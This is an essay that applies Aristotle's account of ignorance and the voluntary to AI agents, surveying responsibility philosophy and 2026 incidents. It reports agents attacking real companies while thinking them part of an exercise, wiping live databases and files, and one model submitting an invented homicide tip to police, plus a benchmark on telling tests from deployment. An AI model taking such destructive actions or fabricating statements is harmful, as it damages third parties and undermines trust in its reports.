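# Aristotle's distinction between acting from ignorance and acting in ignorance, applied to AI

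## Aristotle's two excuses and the place of ignorance

In Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, written around 350 BC, Aristotle distinguishes between acting *from* ignorance and acting *in* ignorance. A person acts from ignorance when he does something because he does not know some fact about it. He acts in ignorance when he does not know what he is doing but something else, such as drink or anger, causes the act. Acting from ignorance can earn him pardon, but acting in ignorance does not, or not by itself. The distinction is part of one of the earliest detailed accounts of when people are to blame, and it bears on recent cases in which AI systems attacked real targets while writing that the targets were simulated.

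Suppose a man hears his father moving about the house at night, takes him for a burglar and strikes him. Suppose instead that he comes home drunk, fails to recognise his father and strikes him. In both cases he does not know whom he is hitting, and he may be wretched about it in the morning. Yet most people would pardon the first blow and blame him for the second. On Aristotle's account, he strikes the first blow because he does not know who is there, and the second because he is drunk. Aristotle gives a similar example in *Book 5* of the *Ethics*, in which a striker knows that he is hitting a man, or one of the people present, but not that the man is his father.

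### Why the voluntary matters

Aristotle discusses ignorance while working out which acts are voluntary (*hekousion*). Virtue has to do with feelings and actions, and people praise and blame only the voluntary ones. They respond to the involuntary ones (*akousion*, literally "unwilling") with pardon and sometimes with pity. Anyone who studies virtue therefore needs to tell the two apart, and so do lawmakers, because they hand out honours and punishments. In Book 5, he adds that a man who fails to return a deposit because someone forces him to keep it has done something unjust only incidentally, and has not committed an act of injustice.

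"Voluntary" is the traditional English translation, but an imperfect one. Bobzien (2014), in *Choice and Moral Responsibility in Nicomachean Ethics iii 1-5*, lists "willing", "intentional" and "witting" as alternatives, and points out that Aristotle has no expression for moral responsibility. In this chapter Aristotle mostly describes how people actually praise and blame. The term also covers more than a modern reader might expect, because Aristotle thinks children and animals act voluntarily, although they do not make choices in his sense, which requires deliberation.

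### Force

For Aristotle, an act can be involuntary because of force or ignorance. (W. D. Ross's translation of *Book 3* has "compulsion" where another has "force".) An act is forced when the origin of the movement lies outside the person and he contributes nothing, as when he is carried somewhere by the wind or by men who have him in their power. *Book 5* has a neater example, in which A takes hold of B's hand and hits C with it, so that B has not voluntarily hit anyone.

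Acts done under threat are harder to classify. Aristotle's examples are a man ordered to do something base by a tyrant who holds his parents and children, and a captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm. Nobody would choose such acts for their own sake, so Aristotle calls them mixed, but he considers them closer to voluntary because the man moves his own limbs and the act is worth choosing at that moment. He allows pardon where the pressure is more than human nature can bear. But he thinks there are perhaps some acts that no pressure excuses, and he finds it absurd that Alcmaeon, in a play by Euripides, claims he was forced to kill his mother. Aristotle also rejects the excuse that pleasure compelled an act. People do everything for the sake of something pleasant or noble, so if such things compelled them, every act would be compulsory.

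Yi (2024), in *Compulsion, Ignorance, and Involuntary Action*, objects that under the strict definition an agent who contributes nothing is not acting, so there is no such thing as a forced action. Yi therefore models the excuse on threats, but only those that make a difference to what the agent does. In Yi's example, George has decided to poison his boss. Just before he does it, Elaine, who also wants the boss dead, threatens him to make him go through with it, and he gladly does. Yi does not count the poisoning as involuntary, because George would have done it without the threat. The objection to the word "action" seems fair but not very damaging, since a man whose hand someone else swings is excused whatever we call the event. George's case is more useful because it shows that an excusing circumstance can be present and make no difference to what the person does. Aristotle's remark about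 the drunk makes much the same point about ignorance.

Hall, in *The Voluntary and the Involuntary in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, thinks that a man can act from ignorance and under compulsion at once. In Hall's example, a hypnotist instructs an unsuspecting man to disbelieve in red lights, and the next day the man drives through every red light on his way to work. Hall thinks Aristotle's definitions wrongly rule out such a combination, because a man who acts from ignorance is still a cause of what he does. One could answer for Aristotle that the hypnotist forced the belief and not the driving. On this answer, the man drove the car himself, and he is excused because he did not know the lights were red.

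### Ignorance

The discussion of ignorance runs from 1110b18 to 1111a21. (The numbers give the page, column and line of Immanuel Bekker's Greek edition, which scholars use to cite all of Aristotle's works.) Aristotle begins with how the person feels after the act. An act done from ignorance is never voluntary, but it is involuntary only if it pains the person and he regrets it. This regret, *metameleia* in Greek, is a pained change of mind on learning what one has done. Someone who learns the truth and feels no vexation did not act voluntarily, because he did not know what he was doing, but he did not act unwillingly either. Because he differs from the man who feels regret, Aristotle says he should "have a name of his own", and calls him "not voluntary" (*ouch hekousion*). Commentators disagree about why a later feeling should affect how an earlier act is classified.

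Aristotle distinguishes between acting from ignorance and acting in ignorance at 1110b24. He does not define the distinction there, but illustrates it with the drunk and the man in a rage, who act because of drink or anger and do not know what they are doing. Most readers take "from" causally, so that an act is done from ignorance only if the ignorance causes it rather than merely accompanying it.

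For Aristotle, pity and pardon depend on ignorance of the particulars, the facts of the single act. People are blamed for ignorance of the universal, a general truth about how to act. A son who believes there is nothing wrong with hitting his father is not pardoned for the belief. Every wicked man is ignorant of what he ought to do, so if that ignorance made acts involuntary, wickedness would always be excused. Aristotle lists six particulars: who is acting, what he is doing, whom or what he is acting on, with what instrument, to what end, and in what manner. Merope, who took her son for an enemy, was wrong about the person she was acting on. Aristotle thinks only a madman could be ignorant of all six, and nobody could fail to know who he himself is. Ignorance of any of the others can make an act involuntary, especially ignorance of the most important ones, which he takes to be the circumstances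 of the act and its end. He repeats that the act must also pain the agent and bring regret.

In the case of the father, the son acts voluntarily if he knows whom he is hitting and nobody is moving his arm. If he hits his father because he takes him for a burglar, and is horrified to learn who it is, he acts involuntarily. If he makes the same mistake but feels no regret on learning the truth, his act is not voluntary rather than involuntary. Aristotle says less about where the drunk belongs. The drunk does not know the relevant particular, so his blow does not seem voluntary, but he does not strike from ignorance either, so he cannot claim that it was involuntary. Bobzien calls the act indirectly rather than directly voluntary, as a foreseeable consequence of drinking that was itself voluntary.

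These conditions are demanding. Grgić (2026), in *Aristotle on when Ignorance is an Excuse*, notes that on a first reading they seem to let "I didn't know" excuse only someone who has had bad luck. Grgić argues for relaxing the conditions somewhat, so that ignorance can legitimately excuse many acts that are not involuntary in the full sense. Aristotle gives a simpler account in his other treatise on ethics, the *Eudemian Ethics*. In a sentence that Yi quotes, he calls whatever a person does both in ignorance and due to ignorance involuntary, without mentioning regret.

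### The voluntary defined

After discussing the two excuses, Aristotle defines a voluntary act as one whose origin is in the agent himself, when he knows the particular facts of what he is doing (1111a22–24). Force defeats the first condition by putting the origin outside the agent, and ignorance defeats the second by removing the knowledge. The definition does not mention regret, so a person who knowingly hits his father and is sorry an hour later has still hit him voluntarily. On Hall's reading, the question of whether the agent repents arises only when he has acted from ignorance.

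Anger and appetite do not make an act involuntary on this definition. Aristotle argues that if they did, no animal or child would ever act voluntarily. He adds that it would be odd to call things a person ought to desire, such as health and learning, involuntary. It would also be odd to claim one's noble acts as one's own but disown the base ones when the same passion produced both. The passions, he says, are no less human than reason, so what a man does out of anger is his own act. If a man in a rage knows whom he is hitting, his anger does not make the blow involuntary. If he is too angry to know, he acts in ignorance, but his anger, not his ignorance, causes the blow.

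### The modern epistemic condition

Modern philosophers have turned the two halves of the definition into two conditions on moral responsibility. The 2012 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* finds both in Aristotle: a control condition, that the act must originate in the agent, and an epistemic condition, that the agent must be aware of what he is doing or bringing about. Cloos's *Responsibility Beyond Belief* illustrates the failure of control with wind, as Aristotle does, using the example of a gust that blows a car door into a bystander. Philosophers long thought that freedom was the difficult part and awareness was fairly straightforward. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* dates the surge of interest in awareness to the first two decades of this century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's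 *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) distinguishes four things of which an agent may need to be aware: the action, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives to it. In its main example, a man presses a wall button that he takes for a light switch. The button starts a treadmill on which a woman is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. The man is ignorant of a particular, which Aristotle's account already covers. Some modern writers disagree with Aristotle about ignorance of moral significance. Miller's *The Epistemic Condition* describes an ancient Greek who keeps a slave-trader's accounts and believes, like everyone he knows, that slavery is permissible. On one view, his ignorance excuses him if nobody could reasonably have expected him to escape it. On another, the belief itself shows a lack of concern for the slaves, and he is to blame. Aristotle's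 remark about the universal puts him nearer to the second, stricter view, but he offers it as an observation about whom people blame and does not argue for it there.

### Language models and AI agents

Applying these questions to an AI system requires knowing roughly how it works. A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time. Its developers set its many internal numbers, or parameters, by training it on very large amounts of text and then training it further to follow instructions and complete tasks. The context is the text available to the model at each step, including its instructions, the user's messages, any documents and what it has written so far. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks using software tools. The model writes a command, such as one to open a web page or run a program, then other software executes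 the command and adds the result to the context. This cycle sometimes repeats for hundreds of steps. Many models also write out reasoning before they act or answer. This reasoning, called the chain of thought, is often the best available record of what the model was treating as true, though it may leave out things that influenced the action. A company can also run thousands of separate instances of one model at the same time. They share the same parameters, but each has its own context, so one instance's context may include the information that a target is a real company's server while the context of another instance working on the same task does not.

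## Whether a machine can be ignorant at all

A stone that rolls down a hill and kills a man does not know that he is there, but nobody would say that it killed him from ignorance. Only something that can know a fact can be ignorant of it. Aristotle makes a similar point about sight in the *Categories*, where he says that we call a thing blind only if it lacks sight when it would naturally have it. His excuse of ignorance can therefore apply to an AI system only if the system is the kind of thing that could have known the missing fact.

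### Stones, animals and madmen

In a passage of the *Eudemian Ethics* (1224a13–30) that Müller (2015) translates and analyses in *Aristotle on Agency and Responsibility in the Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle discusses a stone, which moves upwards by force when someone throws it and downwards by its own nature. Nothing forces the stone to fall, yet Aristotle does not call the fall voluntary. Müller explains that it falls simply because it is a stone, and any other stone of the same size and shape would fall in the same way. Animals have some fixed impulses of this kind, such as a cat's instinct to mark its territory by rubbing against things, but many animals also learn, so that one dog comes to behave differently from another. On Müller's reading, an animal acts voluntarily when it acts on an acquired impulse, and merely by instinct when it acts on a fixed one. Other scholars disagree, partly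 because Aristotle remarks in the same passage that we do not say that a child or an animal "acts".

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says more clearly that animals and children act voluntarily (1111a24–26) but do not choose (1111b8–9). Choice requires reasoning about how to reach an end, but knowing a particular requires much less. In Standard Ebooks' *Book III The Will*, he says that nobody deliberates about whether this is a loaf or whether it is properly baked, because these are "matters of immediate perception". If a dog perceives a loaf on the table and takes it, the act starts in the dog and the dog knows what it is taking, which is all Aristotle's definition of the voluntary requires. Presumably a dog can also be wrong about a particular, as when it bites its owner in the dark.

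Hall would not accept this. He takes Aristotle's remark that only a madman could be ignorant of every particular as a limit on who can be excused by ignorance. On his reading, an act is involuntary through ignorance only if the agent could have known the circumstances. Those circumstances include the aim or consequences of the act, so a being without foresight cannot know them all and cannot act involuntarily from ignorance. By the same reasoning, it cannot act voluntarily either. Hall puts the madman and all non-human animals in this class. He applies the limit only to ignorance, because a being can be carried off by force whatever it is able to know.

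Hall's conclusion about animals conflicts with what Aristotle says at 1111a24–26, and it depends on the premise that animals have no foresight, which is hard to believe of a cat waiting beside a mouse hole. Carron (2019), in *Aristotle on Blaming Animals*, holds that animals and children can meet the knowledge requirement because they are aware of particulars, though not of universals. But one can reject Hall's view of animals and keep his main point, that only a being with the capacity to know can act from ignorance. Hall also thinks this capacity comes in degrees and varies with innate ability and practice. He thinks a child who knows everything it can know about its act still acts less voluntarily than an adult who can understand more.

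Aristotle thinks that people praise and blame voluntary acts, so his view of animals seems to make them fit for blame. Carron accepts that people can rightly blame an animal for a particular act, but not for its character, because only beings capable of choice form characters. He contrasts this with two more cautious readings. Terence Irwin thinks that moral responsibility requires the ability to decide effectively what to do, which excludes both children and animals. Martha Nussbaum excludes animals but includes children, because praise and blame help to form them. All three readings are compatible with a dog knowing, or failing to know, whom it is biting. A machine that could not choose in Aristotle's sense might also be able to know, or fail to know, what it is doing, even if it could not be blamed.

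Müller's contrast between fixed and acquired impulses applies oddly to language models. Two models with the same design will behave differently after different training, much as two dogs do. But instances of one model would tend to behave alike if given the same context, somewhat as stones do, though their contexts may differ.

### The case against machine knowledge

Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, assumes that an AI system can meet neither the control condition nor the knowledge condition for responsibility, because it cannot act freely and cannot "know" what it is doing, in the sense of being aware of it. He concludes that it makes no sense to demand that an AI system act voluntarily or without ignorance. He allows that AI systems can act and decide in some weaker sense, but he calls them "a-responsible",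 meaning that they can be neither responsible nor irresponsible.

Responsibility then stays with the people who develop and use the systems, and they must know what they are doing. It is often hard to establish who is responsible. Coeckelbergh gives the example of the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, apparently after its software had dismissed her as a false positive. Those who might be responsible include the software's developers, the car's manufacturer, Uber, the person using the car, the pedestrian and the state regulator. Developers may also write a face recognition program for medicine that the police later use for surveillance. Because so many people contribute over so long a time, investigators may struggle to work out who did what and when.

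Coeckelbergh openly assumes, without arguing for it, that AI systems lack knowledge. He leaves aside whether they lack it for metaphysical reasons or only by social convention. The difference matters here because a convention could change, and it would not settle whether a system can know anything. If the reason is metaphysical, someone has to explain what awareness adds to having a piece of information and acting on it. His practical conclusion may hold even without this premise, since developers could be answerable for a system that does know things, just as employers sometimes answer for their employees.

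One can argue for the same premise from Aristotle's own requirements for responsibility. On one reading of the *Ethics*, a fully responsible agent must originate the act, act without coercion, know the circumstances and deliberate. A program that gives moral advice seems to meet none of these requirements when a user asks it whether to report a friend for stealing from their employer. The user sets the purpose and decides whether to take the advice. The training data and the user's stated preferences restrict what the program can recommend. It knows only what the user types, and it has no life of its own to draw on in deciding what else to ask. It also lacks practical wisdom, which for Aristotle comes with experience.

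The argument is mistaken about knowledge. Suppose the user does not mention that the friend has been stealing to pay for a child's medicine. The program then lacks a relevant fact, but so would a lawyer who heard the same story, and people would say that the lawyer gave bad advice out of ignorance. The missing fact would show that the program is unable to know things only if the program could not have taken it in when told. AI agents also depend less on a single informant, because they can open files and search the web. The point about experience is stronger, because people often don't see that a fact matters until something similar has happened to them. Still, a lawyer in her first week can know whether her client's friend has a child. Aristotle does not require deliberation for a voluntary act, since he says that children and animals act voluntarily.

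### Knowing that the act is one's own

In *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021) examine the same two conditions and find that neither, as philosophers usually understand it, rules out machines in principle. They adopt the view that an agent has control if it can detect the reasons for and against an act and respond to them. This requires neither conscious deliberation nor a special sense for moral facts. A person may jump into the water to save a drowning child without deliberating, and people notice that a swimmer needs help because she is shouting and waving her arms, which a machine can also detect. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller also consider the objection that a machine's designers are the real source of what it does. They reply that human beings are probably not the source of their actions in any very strong sense either.

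Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller then ask what kind of mental state is involved in knowledge of one's act. Philosophers disagree about whether a responsible agent needs knowledge, justified belief or only reasonable belief, but they all require some kind of belief, so Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller settle for that. They describe belief by what it does: a being that believes something can draw inferences from it, tends to report it sincerely and lets it guide action. Leaving consciousness aside, they see no reason why a machine could not have a state that does all this.

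John Searle would object that a machine's states represent things only because conscious people give them meaning, and that genuine representation depends on consciousness. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller answer with theories that explain representation without appealing to consciousness. On Nicholas Shea's theory, an internal state represents something in the world if it corresponds to that thing, as a map corresponds to a town, and if the system uses the correspondence to produce behaviour that some process has stabilised. Natural selection and learning from feedback are both such processes, so a trained machine's states can represent things.

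They treat awareness similarly. They think responsibility requires that the agent can use the information, whether or not having it feels like anything. They borrow from Neil Levy the idea that an agent is aware of a fact if it can retrieve the fact easily and the fact is guiding what it does. A driver who gets home while thinking about something else is aware of the other cars in this sense, and we can blame him if he hits one. They also cite a 2007 survey by Heather Gray and colleagues, in which people attributed experience but little agency to frogs, and agency but no experience to God. Robots scored lowest on experience and moderately on agency. The survey shows that people can separate experience from agency, but it doesn't show that they are right to do so.

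The example of the driver does not quite prove what Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller need. It shows that someone can know a thing without consciously attending to it. But the driver is a conscious person who could turn his attention to the road at any moment, so his case does not show that a being with no experience at all could know anything. Someone who shares Coeckelbergh's assumption could accept everything about the driver and still deny that a machine knows anything. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller do show that this denial needs an argument, since a machine could do much of what people ordinarily do with a belief.

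The difficulty they emphasise is what the agent must be aware of. They think a machine could represent the moral character of its act, the consequences and the alternatives without much trouble. For moral character, they say, it would need only a way of matching acts and circumstances to labels such as "right" and "wrong". That seems too quick, but it matters little for Aristotle's excuse, which depends on particulars. Awareness of the act itself is harder, because the agent has to recognise the act as its own. In their example, a woman called Marta takes a substance that changes the colour of her nose if she has COVID-19. Bad light hides the change from her, and she sets off for the cinema. A neighbour shouts that Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19. Unless Marta realises that the neighbour means her, she still does not know that she herself is going there with COVID-19.

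Philosophers call a thought about oneself as oneself *de se*. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller adapt an argument of David Lewis's to show that knowing objective facts is not enough for such thought. Two robots, C3PO and R2D2, both know every objective fact about their surroundings, including that R2D2 is beeping and C3PO is talking. It does not follow that either knows which robot it is. Some philosophers explain *de se* thought by consciousness. Sebastián has explained it by the role such states play in keeping an organism alive, and he and Rudy-Hiller see no reason in principle why a machine could not maintain itself in a similar way. They conclude that whether machines can be responsible depends on which theory of *de se* thought is correct. They acknowledge that some philosophers deny that *de se* thought is special. If those philosophers are right, the last obstacle on Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller's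 list would disappear.

An AI agent could be in Marta's position if it read in a log that an instance had deleted some files and did not identify that instance as itself. In ordinary work, though, it does not need to identify itself by name, because the results of its commands appear in its own context. It can therefore track its own acts in practice, although this will not satisfy anyone who thinks *de se* thought requires consciousness.

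### Belief and ignorance in language models

Suppose that an agent's context includes a file describing a server as a copy made for testing. The agent infers that deleting the server's data will harm nobody, says when asked that the server is a copy, and deletes the data. It would have stopped if it had read in a message that real customers were using the server. The agent draws inferences from the proposition that the server is a copy, reports it and acts on it. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller give these as the marks of belief, and it would be natural to explain the deletion by saying that the agent took the server for a copy.

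The word "sincerely" in their account is hard to apply to a language model. A model learns from human writing, and it can produce the sentence "this server is a copy" because it suits a story or because the user seems to expect it. The same words from a person would usually be better evidence of a belief. Models also sometimes answer a question differently when someone rewords it, so it is hard to say that they have a settled view. An agent's actions are therefore better evidence than its statements, especially if one can see whether it acts differently when its information changes.

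The answer also depends on whether the question is about the model or a single instance of it. The model's parameters may store the fact that a certain company exists, while nothing in an instance's context leads the instance to use it. On Levy's account of awareness, the instance would not be aware of a stored fact that it cannot easily retrieve or that does not guide what it does.

"Ignorance" can mean a lack of knowledge or a lack of true belief, and someone who believes the truth for a bad reason lacks only knowledge. Suppose the son in the dark house correctly believes that the man in front of him is his father, but only because he dreamed it. He is ignorant in the first sense, but if he hits the man, hardly anyone would pardon him on the ground that a dream is poor evidence. Aristotle speaks of knowing the particulars, and elsewhere in Book III he separates knowledge from opinion, saying,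 in the translation from Standard Ebooks, that "we may have an opinion about a thing of which we know nothing". Even so, people in cases like Aristotle's seem to be excused because they lack a true belief. They may have a false belief, as Merope did about her son, or no belief on the matter, like a man who repeats a secret because it never occurs to him that it is one.

A language model could have a false belief, or no belief at all, about some fact if it has states enough like beliefs. Its context may contain a false statement about a server, or no information about who owns it. Whether the model could also lack knowledge in the way that an ignorant person does depends on what knowledge requires beyond true belief. If knowledge requires justification, Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller think that a machine could have that too, since on a common view a belief is justified as long as the believer is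 not required to give it up. If knowledge requires consciousness, and machines have none, then a machine lacks knowledge only as a stone does, which is not ignorance. But an agent could still mistake a real server for a copy, and the excuse of ignorance concerns mistakes of this kind. The case for calling an AI agent ignorant is therefore fairly good where its mistake guides a series of actions, and much weaker where the only evidence is a sentence that it wrote.

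Anyone who pleads ignorance on behalf of an AI system faces a dilemma. If the system cannot know anything, it cannot act from ignorance, so the excuse does not apply. But it cannot be at fault either, and any blame must fall on the people who built or used it. If the system can know things, ignorance may excuse it, but it can also do harm knowingly, and someone has to find out which it did. A company whose agent has broken into a stranger's server cannot consistently say that the agent is only a tool and also that it should be excused because it thought the server was a test copy.

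## The six particulars, and how an AI system can be ignorant of each

Aristotle pardons only mistakes about the particulars of an act, so if an AI agent can be ignorant in the way the excuse requires, it matters what the agent is ignorant of. At 1111a3–19 he gives examples of people getting five of the six particulars wrong. He thinks nobody could be wrong about the remaining one, who is acting, but language models often give the wrong answer when asked who they are.

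### Who is acting

Aristotle's reason is that a man who did not know who was acting would have to be unaware of who he was. Even a madman usually knows that. In Sophocles' play, the mad Ajax slaughters a herd of cattle, believing they are the Greek commanders who wronged him, but he knows throughout that he is Ajax.

*Just Ask* (2026) describes tests on 41 language models, 11 of which claimed to come from an organisation that had not made them. Five named OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, four named the Chinese company DeepSeek, and four named Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. These counts overlap because some models gave different answers depending on how the researchers asked. One of the models that named Anthropic came from the French company Mistral. The suggested explanation is that developers train their models on a great deal of text from the best-known laboratories. A model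 that has learned from thousands of replies in which a chatbot introduces itself as OpenAI's will tend to introduce itself the same way.

A model that names the wrong developer is probably not ignorant of who is acting, which is the ignorance Aristotle ruled out. Oedipus believes that he is the son of the king of Corinth, so he is wrong about his parents and his birthplace. But when he strikes an old man at a crossroads, he knows that he is the one striking. If his mistake about himself excuses him for killing his father, it does so because it is also a mistake about the old man, and it belongs on Aristotle's list under the person acted on. The model is similarly wrong about where it comes from, but it can keep track of its own commands without knowing which company trained it.

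A model that names the wrong developer may not hold a false belief, particularly if it names a different one when the question changes. Companies that build products on someone else's model sometimes instruct it to use a name they choose, in which case the model is following instructions rather than making a mistake. What a model writes about its maker also seldom affects anything else it does, so there is little evidence that it believes what it writes.

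Sometimes a model's mistake about itself does affect what it does. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) separates wrong answers about a model's name and background from two other kinds of confusion. In one, a user asks for the link to the model's own service, and the model gives the link to OpenAI's. In the other, the model claims abilities it lacks, such as making medical diagnoses. If the model gives the wrong link because it mistakes itself for OpenAI's product, it seems natural to say that it acted from ignorance. Aristotle could agree without giving up his claim, because the mistake is also about the link, just as Oedipus's was about the old man. False beliefs about one's abilities are harder to place. A man who overestimates his swimming and drags a drowning child under knows who he is and whom he is trying to save. He is wrong about what his attempt will achieve, so perhaps his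 mistake concerns the end of the act.

A model can also be wrong about its own past acts. A person usually remembers what he did a minute ago, but a model has only the text in its context, and someone could add a command that the model never wrote or remove one that it did write. The model might then be wrong about whether it had deleted a file. People can also be wrong about what they have done, as a sleepwalker is the next morning. But Aristotle is talking about someone who is acting now, and a false record of earlier steps does not make the model wrong about who is writing the next command. Whether a model can think of itself as itself at all depends on which theory of first-person thought is right. If it can, Aristotle's claim seems to hold for the act in progress, even when the model gives wrong answers about its name and maker.

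### What the agent is doing

Aristotle gives three examples of people who do not know what they are doing. The first lets something slip in conversation. The second, Aeschylus, was charged with revealing the mysteries, the secret rites of Demeter at Eleusis, and said in his defence that he had not known they were secret. The third lets off a catapult when he only wants to show how it works. Each of them knows part of what he is doing. Aeschylus, for example, knew that he was writing a play, but not that he was giving away a secret.

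On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, did something a little like letting off the catapult. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model had the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". It came to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. It had seen nobody, and the page contained no description. Anthropic told the police about the tip in October, and they found it in their records, marked as spam. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting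 sensitive forms on real websites among the things Claude should not have done, though the company considers the practical effects of all these cases minimal.

At most, the model could have failed to realise that a real police department would get the tip, and it is hard to tell from the tip's wording whether it realised this. One could argue that the model was demonstrating a form, much as the man was demonstrating the catapult, and did not know that it was giving false information to the police. But the man let the catapult off by accident, whereas the model wrote the tip and sent it. The page was about an unsolved homicide, so the purpose of the form was not hard to work out. The "I" who recalled seeing someone was invented, so the statement was untrue whoever received it.

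Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a case that may be closer to Aristotle's. The professor wanted the agent to renumber some pages, but it deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes. If the agent thought the deletion was a step in the renumbering, it knew it was editing files but not that it was destroying the professor's work.

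### The person or thing acted on

Merope, in a lost play by Euripides, mistakes her son for an enemy and is about to kill him when she discovers who he is. She can see that he is a man and is wrong only about which man he is.

A coding agent can make this kind of mistake about a database. Software developers usually keep a live database, which holds their customers' real records, and a test database on which they can try things out. They make the two as alike as they can so that test results will apply to the live one. Often an agent can tell which database it has connected to only from an address in a settings file. Antipov (2026), in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for the test one and wiped it. Backups saved only part of the data. Assuming that the agent would have left the database alone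 had it known it was live, this is a very clear case of ignorance of the thing acted on.

Claude Opus 4.7, one of the AI agents that attacked real targets in 2026, resembles Merope more closely than the agent with the database does. Merope never doubts that the man in front of her is real. According to Anthropic, Claude correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of its exercise because it had the same name as the exercise's fictional target.

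### The instrument

A man may think that his spear has a button on its point when it does not, or that the stone he is throwing is pumice, which is too light to do much damage. He knows he is holding a spear or a stone, but he is wrong about a property that makes it dangerous.

An AI agent's instruments are commands and programs, which it usually knows from descriptions and from examples in its training. Fadilpašić (2026), in *I broke something*, reports that an agent running in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. claudenews (2026), in *When an AI agent gets filesystem access*, an online commentary on the incident, attributes the loss to junctions, which are entries in a Windows folder that look like ordinary folders but point to folders elsewhere on the disk. A command that deletes everything in a folder may follow a junction and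 delete the original files at the other end. If that is what happened, the agent meant to clear away a test environment but used a command that deleted much more than it expected. It was then ignorant of its instrument in the same way as the person in Aristotle's example who thinks a spear has a button on its point when it doesn't.

One could also describe the same mistake as ignorance of the thing acted on, because the agent took live files for part of the test environment. The particulars often overlap. A man who doesn't know that his spear is sharp also doesn't know that he is about to wound someone, so he is ignorant of both what he is doing and what he is doing it with. The overlap doesn't weaken the excuse, since ignorance of any one particular is enough, but it does mean that an AI incident may fall under more than one heading.

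### The end and the manner

Aristotle's example of ignorance of the end is a person who gives someone a drink to save him and kills him instead. The person is wrong about what his act will lead to. It would be odd for him not to know his own purpose, and Aristotle does not suggest this.

AI agents usually get their purposes from people, which gives them another way to be wrong. Suppose a user asks an agent to look for weak passwords on a network, saying he wants to check his own company's security, when the network belongs to a stranger he intends to rob. The agent, as far as it has an aim, is trying to protect the company, but the user is trying to steal. A locksmith who opens a door for a man who says he has lost his key can be deceived in the same way. The agents in the 2026 incidents were told that their exercise had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection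 open. Nobody had lied to them about the purpose of the exercise. If they believed their instructions, they were more like the person with the medicine, who knows his purpose but whose act does something else.

Aristotle's example of ignorance of an act's manner is a man who means only to touch his sparring opponent but hits him hard. Computer commands do not differ in force, but they do differ in how many files they affect and how easily their effects can be undone. Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *C'est entièrement la faute de ce type* ("It's entirely this guy's fault") that PocketOS lost three months of customer data to an AI agent in nine seconds. The company's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the coding tool Cursor and the model Claude Opus, among others, while many people online blamed him. An agent that deleted data in the mistaken belief that it could restore it would be like the man who meant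 only a light touch, but the loss alone does not show that this agent believed that. The speed also matters, because someone deleting records by hand would see the first ones disappear and might stop.

An agent could also misjudge the force of its act because it does not know how many other instances are doing the same thing. One request to a small website does no harm, but ten thousand instances each sending one at the same moment could bring it down.

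### A test or the real thing

Suppose someone has replaced the blunt sword in a production of *Hamlet* with a sharp one, and the actor playing Hamlet thrusts it through the curtain and kills his colleague. His obvious mistake is about the instrument, and it is almost the same mistake that Aristotle's man with the spear makes. Because he doesn't know the sword is sharp, he also doesn't know that he is killing someone, and he thinks his thrust will entertain an audience. So he is wrong about the two particulars that matter most to Aristotle, the circumstances and the end.

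An AI agent that mistakes a real server for a test copy is in the actor's position. It has one false belief about one object, and its other mistakes follow from that. Another agent might believe that its whole environment is a simulation, including every website and every person who answers its messages. That agent would be more like a man who thinks he is on a stage when he is in the street. It still knows a good deal, such as which commands it is sending and to which addresses, so unlike the madman, it is not ignorant of everything. But for its belief to be true, a great many things would have to be different from how they seem.

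Whether an AI system is being tested is also a separate question from whether its actions have real effects. Haiku 4.5 was carrying out an automated task for Anthropic when it sent its tip, and the police department was real. The agents in the 2026 incidents were taking part in tests of their abilities, so an agent that concluded it was being tested would have been right. It would have been wrong only if it also concluded that nothing it did could affect anyone outside the test. Similarly, an actor who knows he is in a play can still kill someone with a sharp sword. The particular that matters for the excuse is whether a real server or person is at the other end.

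Most measurements concern the first question. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 language models could tell records of evaluations from records of deployment, meaning ordinary use. The records, 413 from evaluations and 333 from deployment, showed conversations and agents at work. The researchers first found which questions drew the best answers from each model, then asked it up to five questions about each record. They scored the models by AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a model will rate a random evaluation record as more test-like than a random deployment record. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The scores ran from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Haiku would rank about one pair in four the wrong way round, and Opus about one in nine. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google,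 the newest from each company did best, and all three companies have released newer models since.

Li and colleagues regard these figures as an upper limit on how well a model would do unprompted, since a model that cannot tell the difference when asked is unlikely to notice it on its own. The models were also reading finished records, whereas an agent has to judge while it works. They seem to have relied partly on style, since all of them tended to rate conversations with Claude models as more like ordinary use than conversations with other models, whatever the topic. The wording of the question also made a large difference. When asked about the motivation for certain tasks, GPT-5.4 almost always answered that someone wanted practical work done. When asked where the same tasks came from, it usually answered that they came from a test. The two answers are compatible, because a tester can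 set a practical task.

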